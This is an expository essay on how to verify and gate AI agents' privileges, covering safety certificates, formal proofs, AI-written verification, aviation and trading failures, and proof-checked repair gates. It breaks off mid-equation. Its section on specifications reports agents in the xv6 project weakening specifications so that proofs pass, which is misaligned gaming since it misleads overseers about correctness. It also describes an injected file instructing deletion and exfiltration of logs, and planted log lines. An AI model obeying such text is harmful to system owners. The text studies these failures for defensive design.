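A proof could in principle replace testing, because a frozen network is a fixed list of arithmetic operations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a solver called Reluplex and applied it to networks that advise how to avoid another aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and has 300 neurons. A neuron outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative ("off") and the sum itself otherwise ("on"). For any given pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is linear, and a solver can check a property with ordinary algebra. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex reduced the work by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary.

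Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only narrow properties, for instance that no small change to the pixels of one particular picture will change its label.

The models behind agents are far larger, and an agent runs its model again for every token, with its earlier output as part of the new input. Better solvers might reduce that obstacle, but the missing specification is harder to supply. "The other aircraft is distant and much slower" is a range of values for two or three inputs, and a solver can check the network's output across that whole range. The same method doesn't work for "somebody still needs this volume", which doesn't correspond to any range of token values. A company that rents a hosted model also usually has no access to its weights, and a proof about one set of weights would not apply to the next set. An agent that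 acts directly therefore has to be verified by statistical testing.

### Checking fixed rules

A gate with fixed rules can be small enough to check completely. If its decision depends on ten yes-or-no facts, a program can try all 1,024 combinations in well under a second. Payment totals and dates have too many possible values to try them all, so engineers would test both sides of each threshold or prove that the code follows the rule.

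Deciding the right answer in each case is the slower work. Engineers also have to show that the facts come from a reliable record and that the agent can't reach the same action by another route. None of this depends on which model makes the proposals, so the results still hold if the model is replaced, unless the new one has new tools or credentials.

Goal-setting takes even less work to check when the range is small, as with the 61 permitted retention periods. A new model can only pick a different period from those 61.

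Putting a judge inside the gate brings back much of the work of testing. The calibration guarantee described earlier, from *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), holds only if forbidden actions in deployment resemble the examples used for calibration. A new agent model may make different mistakes, and its owner would then have to collect and label forbidden actions again, even though the judge is the same.

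### A certificate from ordinary logs

Some harm comes from a sequence of calls that each look acceptable, and a call doesn't always have the effect the agent intended. In October 2026, Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, proposed a gate for such cases. It comes with a limit on the probability of irreversible harm during a whole task, and the limit holds for any model behind the gate. The method has four steps:

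1. Engineers choose a few predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about the environment. For a file system, they might record whether the agent is in a protected directory, has permission to write, has confirmation for the change, and has issued a destructive call. The combined answers are the state. A finite list of action types, including one that halts the agent and hands over to a person, completes the description.
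2. They treat the system as a finite Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action.
3. They count what happened after each action in each state in the logs, and draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the probabilities that the logs can't rule out.
4. They compute the worst case over both the agent's choices and the confidence sets.

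The last step works backwards from the end of the task. Let $\bar V_j(s)$ be the limit on the probability of harm within $j$ more calls from state $s$. It is 1 in a harmful state and 0 after a halt. With no calls left, it is 0 in every other safe state too. For $j$ calls,

$$\bar V_j(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \; \max_{q \in C_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \bar V_{j-1}(s'),$$

where $D(s)$ contains the actions that the gate permits in state $s$, and $C_{s,a}$ is the confidence set for action $a$ there. The first maximum assumes the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action. This is why the limit does not depend on the model. The second assumes the environment is as dangerous as the logs allow.

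The size of each confidence set determines how much data the method needs. Baheri and Wei give its radius as

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^m-2)\,R}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of logged visits to that state and action, $m$ is the number of possible outcomes, $R$ is the number of such state-action pairs (the "rows" of the model), and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. The radius measures the total change across all outcomes. Moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another changes both by a point, so at most $\beta/2$ can move.

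With 2 outcomes, 20 rows and 95% confidence, the logarithm is $\ln 800 \approx 6.68$. After 2,000 visits to a row, $\beta$ is about 0.082, which leaves about 4 percentage points of uncertainty per step. If an action could cause harm but the logs contain none, the risk could still be about 4% in the worst case each time the agent takes that action, or about 34% over ten calls. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.1 percentage points per step requires about 3.3 million visits to each such row, which would take more than 180 years at 50 visits a day.

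Much of this figure comes from the formula rather than the problem, because the formula has to cover every possible observed frequency and its margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of visits. When the logs contain no harmful outcomes, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives a much tighter limit. Adjusted to cover all 20 rows at once, that limit is $\ln(20/0.05)/n$, or about 0.3 points after 2,000 visits. About 6,000 clean visits would bring it to 0.1 point. Baheri and Wei list an earlier method for simulators that uses exact limits of this kind. Applying such limits to their logs looks like the obvious improvement for rare harms.

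### Why forbidding an action needs no data

The recursion covers only permitted actions, so it doesn't use the rows for forbidden ones. If the gate never lets the agent delete a production volume, nobody has to estimate what a deletion would do. A gate that permits only halting has a certified risk of zero without any logs, but the agent can't do anything useful.

If a permitted action has too few visits, its confidence set contains every probability distribution over the outcomes that engineers listed as possible. If one of those outcomes is harmful, the worst case gives it a probability of 1, and the gate will normally have to block the action to meet its target. The logs therefore need to cover normal work, but they don't need to contain any accidents.

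Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system, using logs of 4,000 jobs run by a well-behaved scripted agent. The logs contained none of the dangerous sequences. A simpler gate treated the observed frequencies as exact, so it assigned unseen hazards a probability of zero, certified zero risk and permitted everything. An adversary operating behind that gate caused harm every time. The cautious gate forbade 4.2% of the possible state-action pairs, and the adversary caused no harm. A third gate, which blocked any pair that appeared fewer than ten times in the logs, was also safe but forbade 80.2%.

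### What the certificate assumes

The guarantee holds only if the list of possible outcomes is complete. If a tool can return something the engineers left out, the limit may be wrong however many logs they have. The guarantee also assumes that halting is always safe, which is false if an agent has cancelled an old access key but not yet issued the new one. Finally, the environment must respond to a call in the same way whichever model sends it, and the engineers must choose the number of visits they will use before they look at the logs.

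The Markov assumption is the most demanding. It means that once the predicates and the action are known, nothing else in the history affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei allow for some error in this assumption. If the history can change the outcome probabilities by a total of $\eta$, this adds at most $T\eta/2$ to the limit for a task of $T$ calls. With $\eta = 0.08$ and ten calls, the limit can rise by as much as 40 percentage points.

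A proposed statistical test looks for traces of history in the logs. It found none in the complete file-system model, and when the predicate for confirmation was removed, it flagged 4 of the 7 rows it could examine. But the test can only reveal dependence on the facts it compares, so it could entirely miss the absence of a predicate such as "a customer's only copy is on this volume".

Baheri and Wei then tested one gate with seven controllers: the scripted agent and three open Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each model run at two temperature settings. Every controller attempted 150 jobs, 39 of which included a file with an instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. None of the 1,050 jobs ended in harm with the gate, whereas without it the share that did ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers.

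By the rule of three, zero harmful outcomes in 150 jobs puts an upper bound of about 2% on each controller's rate, and zero in 1,050 puts an upper bound of 0.29% on their average rate. The certificate is a stronger claim if its assumptions hold. The test confirms that the gate works as the theorem predicts and that nobody had to rebuild it for a new model. It can't show that engineers would find a sufficient set of predicates for a company's live servers, because the researchers had built the sandbox and so knew which facts mattered.

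On a small grid where the true risk was known, one gate had a certified risk of 7.2% and an actual worst-case risk of 0.9%. Because the method was cautious, the gate forbade 50.5% of the available state-action pairs. It would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used all the logged data instead of a number of visits fixed in advance.

### What it cost to prove a kernel correct

Formal verification can prove that code too large to test in every case meets its specification for every input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core that controls the hardware and isolates programs from each other. A gate or baseline controller that shares a computer with an agent needs this isolation because the agent could otherwise corrupt it.

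Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports that it verified 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C with a handwritten proof of 200,000 lines. The whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) puts the proof of functional correctness at 20 person-years. At that rate, each person verified roughly one and a half lines per working day.

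Each further guarantee took more work. A proof that the kernel keeps one partition's data confidential from another took about 40.7 person-months. Nearly half of that went into changing the abstract specification and repairing the earlier proofs to match. The proof assumes that devices can't write directly to memory, and it does not cover leaks through timing.

Few companies would put 20 person-years of work into protecting a storage gate. They could build on a kernel that someone else has verified, but each change to their own code would still need a new proof.

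### Machine-written proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced a much cheaper way to obtain some proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

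The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzz testing, in which a program feeds a library huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes. Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 MB instead of a sample, and they show that the test programs exit normally without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

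The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that is easier to model than the x86 chips in most servers. A company running the same library on x86 would need another proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, also written with AI models under expert guidance.

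A closer comparison with seL4 is the MIT project described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), which used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, including the time to build the framework, which is a little over half a person-year even if both researchers worked every day. The comparison somewhat favors the newer project, because it could build on two decades of tools and its theorems do not cover leaks between processes or guarantee that programs keep making progress. But those advantages alone do not explain a difference of more than thirtyfold.

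Easier proof maintenance may matter even more for gates, whose rules change often. Any edit to the xv6 kernel shifts addresses throughout the compiled code and breaks proofs across the project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that an agent could repair all the broken proofs within several hours each time.

Kleppmann anticipated this change in the economics in *Prediction* (2025). He argued that writing proofs suits language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. An unreliable model can therefore do the work without anyone having to trust it. The arrangement resembles Sha's sorting example, which pairs a fast component that nobody can verify with a small verified check on its output.

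### Whether cheaper proofs shift the balance

Language models are making proofs easier to produce, which mostly favours deterministic controllers. Proving a property of a gate or a baseline controller used to be out of reach for ordinary companies and may now take weeks. Agents have not become comparably easier to verify, because someone would still have to work out what property to prove about them.

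The saving in verification effort is smallest for the simplest gates, because a check on ten facts doesn't need a proof. It is larger for the code around a gate, such as the kernel that isolates it or the library that reads the agent's request, and for controllers with too many rules to test exhaustively. An agent could write a long, specialized controller together with its proof, and the owner could run the controller without the agent.

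A proof about the software is also only part of the work of verifying a Simplex system. Engineers still need trials on the plant to set the safety margin, as with the delivery robot, because wheel slip remains however many proofs a language model writes.

### Writing the specification

A checker confirms that the code meets the specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification is right. This was unusually easy for the 123 libraries, because almost nobody wants a library to crash and the existing fuzz tests already defined what to run. OpenNET also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard, which served as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes how AI translated 1,276 textbook statements between two proof languages. The textbook had already fixed what each statement should mean, and the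 translation took about 2 person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

No such document exists for a company's rules about which volumes an agent may delete. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but they cite good evidence. In one study, an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in a proof language, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Another system had to formalize a deliberately wrong step, "if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$" (the right answer is 45). The system declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the premise was impossible and the false conclusion became provable.

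Early in MIT's xv6 project, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make its proof easier, or weakened the function's promised result until it meant nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced the problem by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files and making clear which files the agents could edit.

A high success rate from the checker can therefore be weak evidence that the programs are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that generates programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on a set of simple programming tasks. Of those, 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification. The system's prompt had not asked for such statements, so they blame the way people report these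 figures rather than the system. Their own system requires the link to a specification, but 11.5% to 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

Engineers can easily make the same mistake with a gate. Suppose they prove that the gate approves a deletion only if the request's environment field is "staging". If the agent fills in that field, the proof is still valid, but the gate can approve deleting a production volume that the agent has mislabeled as "staging".

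Some requirements are hard even to write down. Wayne (2026), who teaches TLA+, a popular language for specifying designs, warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that the language can't express some properties. The remaining work therefore falls mostly to people who know the business and can read a formal rule closely enough to notice what it leaves out.

### The costs compared

| Arrangement | What someone has to show | Method and amount of work | When the model changes |
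|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action | Harm is rare enough in real jobs | About $3/p$ clean trials for a tolerated rate $p$ | Repeat the test |
| Gate with fixed rules | The rules are right and the agent can't avoid them | All cases for a small gate (1,024 for ten facts), otherwise a proof | Check for new tools and credentials |
| Gate with a judge | The judge misses few forbidden actions | At least 399 labelled forbidden actions for 20 calls and a 5% target | Collect new examples and recalibrate |
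| Gate with a certificate from logs | The predicates and possible outcomes are complete | 2,000 visits per row for 4 points of doubt per step; 3.3 million for 0.1 | Nothing, if the environment and tools stay the same |
| Goal-setting | The worst permitted value is tolerable | A check of each value or of the extremes | Nothing, if the range stays the same |
| Simplex architecture | The decision module, baseline controller and plant model are right | Proofs, plus trials on the plant | Nothing for the verified parts |
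| Controller alone | The controller does the whole job safely | Ordinary tests or a proof | No model to replace |

The last column favours conventional code more strongly when a supplier updates its models more often. If a new model arrives every three months, an owner with a direct agent has to run four full tests a year, while an owner with a fixed gate has to verify the gate once and then verify any changes to its rules.

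### Running costs

Even after a gate has been verified, it adds some delay each time it checks an action. The delay from a fixed rule is usually negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond. A judge adds another model call, and a person's approval may add hours.

Refusals also add delay, because the agent has to propose something else. In the seven-controller test, the gate blocked 6.5 proposals per 100 completed calls from the 7-billion-parameter model at temperature zero, and 43.4 from the 3-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model needed about a third more queries to complete the same number of calls. It also completed far more jobs than it had without the gate, because after a refusal it often went back to get the confirmation it had skipped.

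False blocks make tasks fail and take up people's time. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls a day, the gate wrongly blocks 1% of them, and each takes somebody five minutes to sort out. That is 50 minutes a day, or about 200 hours over a working year. At 0.1%, it would be about 20 hours. The owner of a busy agent may save more time by making one rule more precise than by speeding up the gate.

The rules also need upkeep. When a hosting company adds a tool or changes what an old one does, somebody has to decide which calls to permit and check the rules again. With a certificate from logs, a new tool starts with no visits, so the gate blocks it wherever it could do harm, and the blocked tool never builds up a record. The owner has to collect the first 2,000 visits another way, such as in a test environment that responds as the real one does or during a period when a person approves each call.

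## What is lost when fixed rules hold the privilege

The case for deterministic controllers is strongest when we assume that their rules are right and leave enough room for useful work. If either assumption fails, moving a privilege to conventional code may do more harm than leaving it with an agent.

### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. About half of the analysis in the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, covers how Boeing designed and certified MCAS.

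The MCAS software on Lion Air Flight 610 appears to have done what its specification required, but the specification was wrong. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one false reading could trigger it, according to the contributing factors quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The sensor on this aircraft was miscalibrated. The aircraft had a second sensor, but World of Aviation reports that the alert that should have warned the pilots when the two disagreed was not enabled.

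Boeing was also counting on the pilots to correct a false activation. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, it followed official guidance that they would respond within three seconds, and did not examine what would happen if MCAS activated falsely and repeatedly. The Lion Air crew took longer, and neither their manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS. Boeing had relied on these assumptions when its hazard assessment classed a false activation as "Major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so the mistake about pilots also reduced the scrutiny that might have exposed it.

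In 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes four nose-down activations in a row, all from one invalid sensor reading. The function's repeatability offered no protection, because the same kind of bad input produced the same wrong response as in the first crash.

### Knight Capital

The failure at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, was in deployment. In July 2012 Knight was installing new code in the program that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers.

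The SEC order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly while the eighth ran a function called Power Peg. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. But Knight had moved the counting step in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept trading. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

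An agent that takes several seconds to make each decision could hardly have placed so many orders in that time. The SEC says the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. That risk is a drawback of giving conventional code a privilege it can use thousands of times a second.

Still, the most obvious repairs in both cases are additional fixed rules, so neither case is a good argument for giving the privilege to a language model. MCAS could have compared the two sensors, and Knight could have stopped its router whenever far more shares went out than customers had ordered. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The SEC also thought a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the loss.

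The better argument for a language model is that it could probably have noticed a warning that Knight's staff did not act on and alerted someone. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A language model would not have needed permission to trade to flag these messages as odd.

### A gate that blocked every repair

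Fixed rules can also do harm by preventing action. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies language models that propose repairs to cloud systems, such as a database failover. A replicated database keeps copies on several servers, and one of them, the primary, accepts changes. If the primary stops answering, a failover promotes another copy. This is the right response if the primary has crashed, but if it is still running behind a broken network link, the failover creates two primaries that accept conflicting changes.

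He and Yu's gate works as follows:

1. A model proposes a repair and submits a proof, which is a chain of rules leading from sensor readings to the condition that would justify the repair.
2. Conventional code checks each step. It also counts how many proofs rest on entirely separate sources, such as database queries, a management connection and the store that records which server is primary. In the failover example it requires three. Five agents that all cite the same failed query count as one source.
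3. The gate keeps a list $B$ of possible explanations, such as "crashed" and "cut off". It removes an explanation only when enough separate sources contradict it.
4. It allows a repair only if the repair is safe under every explanation that remains. Otherwise it runs a read-only check to learn more, or asks a person.

If $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions that are safe under explanation $s$, a repair $a$ has to satisfy

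$$a \in \bigcap_{s \in B} A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

When the only evidence is a failed query, the primary may have crashed or may be cut off from the network. Promoting a copy is safe only in the first case, and rerouting traffic is safe only in the second. Because no repair is safe in both cases, the gate must collect more evidence.

In a pilot, five models handled 40 incidents, 19 of which needed a repair. An early version of the gate allowed no unsafe actions, but it also blocked all 19 repairs and ran none of the 549 read-only checks that the models requested. When the models debated and voted instead, they authorized three unsafe actions.

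Strict proof rules explain only part of this. The gate rejected 140 of 284 proofs, but 95 of those were valid. The prototype had tied each proof to its author's final vote, so when a cautious model proved its point but voted to investigate further, the gate rejected the proof. The other 45 contained mistakes, mostly in matching evidence to rules.

He and Yu separated the proofs from the votes, gave the models a fixed vocabulary for writing proofs, and let the gate run read-only checks. They first replayed the models' recorded replies from the pilot and later tested live models on new incidents.

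| Test | Source of the proofs | Warranted repairs allowed | Unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 40 incidents | Five live models | 0 of 19 | 0 of 40 |
| Replay with proofs separated from votes | Recorded replies | 5 of 19 | 0 of 40 |
| Replay with read-only checks as well | Recorded replies, completed by code | 19 of 19 | 0 of 40 |
| 36 new incidents, no read-only checks | Live models | 4 of 9 | 0 of 31 |
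| 36 new incidents, full gate | Live models | 9 of 9 | 0 of 31 |
| 12 further incidents, 20 runs each | One live model | 60 of 80 | 0 of 220 |
| The same 240 runs, replayed | Recorded replies, completed by code | 80 of 80 | 0 of 220 |

The last column leaves out incidents in which He and Yu deliberately broke one of the gate's assumptions.

The recovery from 0 to 19 repairs is weak evidence about the models, because ordinary code recovered 14 of the repairs by filling in rules that the models had left out. Separating proofs from votes recovered the other five. The 9 out of 9 with live models is better evidence, but He and Yu wrote and labelled all the incidents themselves, and they had already fixed the gate after an earlier version allowed an unsafe action on the same set. They then repeated the live test five times with each of three line-ups of models. The gate allowed 133 of 135 warranted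 repairs and no unsafe action in 465 runs, but those runs covered only 31 different incidents.

A gate can block warranted repairs when a model leaves out part of a proof. In the 12 further incidents, the model missed 20 of 80 warranted repairs for this reason, all in two incidents. Code that derived the missing steps recovered all 20.

However, one of the 12 incidents contained a deliberately wrong rule that made an unsafe repair look justified. In 20 runs, the model on its own never completed the proof needed to justify the repair, so the gate never allowed it. The added code applied the rule, and the gate allowed the unsafe repair all 20 times. This is probably the study's best evidence for leaving some discretion with a model, but it would be a mistake to rely on it. When He and Yu ran the incident with models from three families, the two Claude models again left out the wrong rule, but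 the GPT and Qwen models applied it, and the gate allowed the repair.

### Small tasks, large rule sets and messy text

He and Yu also ask when a language model is worth having once someone has written down the rules. They distinguish small structured tasks, large sets of rules, and incidents described in ordinary text.

He and Yu conclude that a deterministic controller on its own is faster, cheaper and more reliable for small structured tasks. They tested this on a running database cluster managed by Patroni, a program that performs failovers by fixed rules. When they killed the primary, Patroni promoted another copy in about 10 seconds. With Patroni's automatic mode paused and a model proposing the failover, promotion took 57 to 67 seconds, including 35 seconds waiting for the old primary's claim to expire. They caution that the two times reflect different policies. But they acknowledge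 that a conventional program reading the same three signals as the model would have made the same decision, and that Patroni and its coordination store prevented a second primary in every trial.

Most of the paper's own benchmark also seems to belong in this category. Each kind of system had two or three possible explanations and at most 41 rules. When scripted software replaced the models on the 36 new incidents, it also got all nine repairs through. An owner with problems of this size would therefore lose little by leaving out the language model.

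Large rule sets are different because finding a solution can be much harder than checking one. Suppose an operator needs to move 20 databases between servers that have little spare room. The moves can happen in $20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. A program can check any proposed order in 20 steps, confirming that each move fits and that every database keeps a working copy. A good search program would not try every order, but it could still take a very long time on a hard case. An untrusted model can therefore do the searching, like the fast sorter in Sha's example, and a wrong answer only wastes time.

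He and Yu compared searching for a proof with checking one, using 33 sensor readings, proofs of one to four steps, and up to 250 irrelevant rules. One program derived every conclusion it could, up to a limit of 512 derivations. It solved 8 of 16 problems, and none with 80 or more irrelevant rules. When another program submitted only the relevant proof, the checker accepted all 16, taking 0.07 to 0.28 milliseconds each. A typical call to a language model in the pilot took about 16 seconds, so an owner who already waits for the model would not notice the time added by the check.

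The experiment is weaker evidence that the search needs a language model. The exhaustive program hit its limit in under 4 milliseconds, so it might have solved more problems with a higher limit. He and Yu keep the limit low so that the trusted code stays predictable, but an untrusted search program could run for much longer. The program that found the relevant proofs was also ordinary deterministic software. He and Yu leave open how well live models would search long chains of rules, and the omissions in the 12-incident test suggest that models could have trouble with this.

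The case for a model seems strongest when the input is ordinary text. Incidents often begin with customer complaints, error logs and notes about recent changes, which fixed rules cannot interpret unless somebody foresaw the wording. A model that read Knight's 97 emails, for example, could have requested a comparison of the code on all eight servers, and a short program could have run it and found the server that differed.

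Under He and Yu's design, the model can use the text to decide where to look, but not as evidence. Each proof must start from a reading signed by an approved sensor, so a false line planted in a log cannot justify a failover. The line could still distract the model during an emergency or lead it to choose the less useful of two safe repairs. He and Yu argue for using text this way more than they test it, since each incident in their benchmark consists of one to nine structured readings.

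### Letting the model tune a certified controller

Goal-setting keeps some of a model's judgement by letting the model adjust a controller that engineers have already certified. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys such designs in robots, vehicles, power grids and communication networks. The model sets targets, limits or gains every few seconds or minutes, while the controller reacts to the machine within milliseconds. In LanguageMPC, a driving system covered in the survey, a language model changes the settings of a controller that plans a short distance ahead. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, likewise see language models as extending what control engineers can do rather than as replacements.

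Du and Chan find that guarantees get weaker as the model comes closer to controlling the machine directly. If a model helps design a controller offline, engineers can verify the result by the usual methods before using it. If the model tunes the controller during operation, the controller can still keep the machine stable. If the model issues the commands itself, the evidence is mostly empirical.

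A refrigerated warehouse shows what stability does and does not guarantee. Let $x$ be the temperature and $\theta$ the target that the model chooses, and suppose the controller closes the gap at a rate $k$, so that $\dot{x} = -k(x - \theta)$. If the ideal target is $\theta^*$ and the model is wrong by $\delta$, then

$$x(t) - \theta^* = \big(x(0) - \theta^*\big)e^{-kt} + \delta\,\big(1 - e^{-kt}\big).$$

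The first term fades, and the temperature ends up off by exactly $\delta$. If the controller accepts only targets from 2 to 8 °C and the ideal is 4 °C, the temperature can end up at most 4 degrees from the ideal, whatever the model produces. But if the shipment spoils above 5 °C and the model chooses 8 °C, the controller will hold the warehouse at 8 °C and ruin the shipment.

Control engineers call the general property input-to-state stability, which means that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation. Du and Chan treat the model's error as the disturbance. They describe the resulting argument as "a design template, not a theorem", because engineers must prove its assumptions separately for each system. The hardest assumption to prove is a limit on the model's error, which Du and Chan consider the field's most important open theoretical problem. A model can be confident when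 it is wrong, so its stated probabilities do not show how often it errs. Restricting the permitted values, as in the warehouse, partly avoids the problem by limiting the error, but that limit is only as tight as the permitted range.

If a call to the model times out, the controller keeps the last target and the machine remains stable, but that target may no longer be right, for instance because a new shipment has arrived. A slow answer causes a similar problem, since the model chose the target using older readings.

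Checking each permitted value separately may not be enough if the model changes the controller's gains or mode, because a machine that is stable under each of two settings can become unstable when something keeps switching between them. Suppose that $t$ minutes after each change, a deviation is at most $3e^{-0.1t}$ times its earlier size, so it may grow briefly before it shrinks. If the model changes the setting every 5 minutes, the limit is $3e^{-0.5} \approx 1.8$ per change, so the deviation could keep growing. If a timer in the controller blocks further changes for at least 11 minutes, the factor falls below 1 and the deviation has to shrink. Du and Chan report that researchers have hardly analysed stability when language models trigger such switches.

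One model may also tune many controllers, and Du and Chan warn that a single hallucinated configuration could misdirect several control loops at once. Suppose 200 warehouses each have their own operator, who chooses a bad target on 1% of days. If the mistakes are independent, about two warehouses have a bad target on a typical day. If one model sets a common target and is wrong on 1% of days, the average is the same, but all 200 warehouses have a bad target on the same days. Introducing a new target at a few warehouses first would limit the damage.

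Narrowing the permitted range reduces the harm a bad target can do, but it may also exclude the right one. With a range of 3 to 5 °C, no target could spoil the shipment in the example by being too warm, but the model also could not choose 8 °C for goods that need it. It would be better for code to look up each shipment's limits and offer the model only the targets within them. If the record also specifies the best target, the code can set it and the model isn't needed. The model is useful when the relevant information is outside the record, such as in a driver's note that the truck's refrigeration failed for three hours on the way.

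## How to assign a privilege: criteria and four worked cases

An agent that reads a driver's note and picks a storage temperature might also order packaging and delete old sensor logs. The owner should decide on each of these privileges separately. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system that assigns privileges this way to agents that help scientists run large computing jobs. The agents can read data and edit files in the user's own directories without asking, but a person has to approve every job submission and any write outside those directories.

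### Five questions about a single action

The owner should first ask whether anyone can undo the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation costs too much. Engineers can sometimes make an action reversible. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a snapshot before every destructive action so that local changes can be undone, though it notes that emails and calls to outside services may stay irreversible. Some actions can be undone only for a limited time, as with Railway's 48-hour delay.

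The next question is whether engineers can write the policy using only facts that conventional code can look up. Often they can write only part of it this way. For example, code can check the payee on an invoice, but not whether the supplier did the work properly.

The owner also needs to know what happens if nobody acts. A gate works mostly by blocking actions, so it suits actions that can wait. If waiting also causes harm, the design needs a baseline controller that does something useful.

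A language model usually takes seconds to answer, so if a decision has to come faster, the agent can at most set targets in advance. If the decision can wait for hours, a person can approve it.

The last question is how much evidence there is of how this agent, with its current model and tools, behaves on this kind of input. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that evidence that an agent is competent does not establish that it resists planted instructions.

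| Question | Answer that favours direct action | Answer that favours another arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo the action? | Yes, and mistakes surface in time | No: a gate, goal-setting or a controller |
| Can code check the policy? | No, but mistakes are cheap | Yes: a gate, or a controller alone if the facts also determine the right action |
| Is there a safe default? | Stopping the agent is harmless | Refusing is harmless: a gate. Only a particular action is safe: a Simplex architecture |
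| How fast must the decision come? | In seconds or longer | Faster than the model: a controller, perhaps with targets from the agent |
| How much evidence is there? | Thousands of comparable cases | Few cases, or input from attackers: a gate or goal-setting |

These answers often conflict. An email to a customer is irreversible, which favours a gate, but code can check little of what makes an email harmful. The owner could have a person approve each message, or hold messages for ten minutes so that someone can cancel them. When answers conflict, reversibility should probably count most, because a wrong answer to another question does less harm if the action can be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine tasks with low stakes and high reversibility, and making permissions for high-stakes tasks depend on the current risk.

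Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a simulation in *CASEL* to test how much reversibility matters. Their system multiplies an action's probability of failure by its consequence, then chooses among running the action, checking it again, trying it in a sandbox and asking a person. The sandbox is available only for reversible actions, and human approval only for serious irreversible ones. Harmful side effects occurred in 7.0% of simulated jobs, compared with 14.8% when a gate ranked actions by uncertainty alone and 15.5% when the system could only check actions again. However, the researchers assumed that a sandbox removes 85% of errors, a person 96% and a second check 58%, so part of the result follows from those assumptions.

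### An expected-loss comparison

A small calculation shows how the size of the possible loss affects the choice. All of its figures are invented. The agent violates policy in 0.1% of its proposals, and each violation that takes effect costs $L$ dollars. A gate misses 5% of the violations and falsely blocks 2% of the other proposals, at a cost of $20 each. A deterministic controller makes a harmful error in one of every 100,000 cases that come in, but its rules cannot serve 30% of cases, which are worth $10 each. Leaving out the cost of verification, the expected cost per case is

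$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct action:}\quad & 0.001L \\
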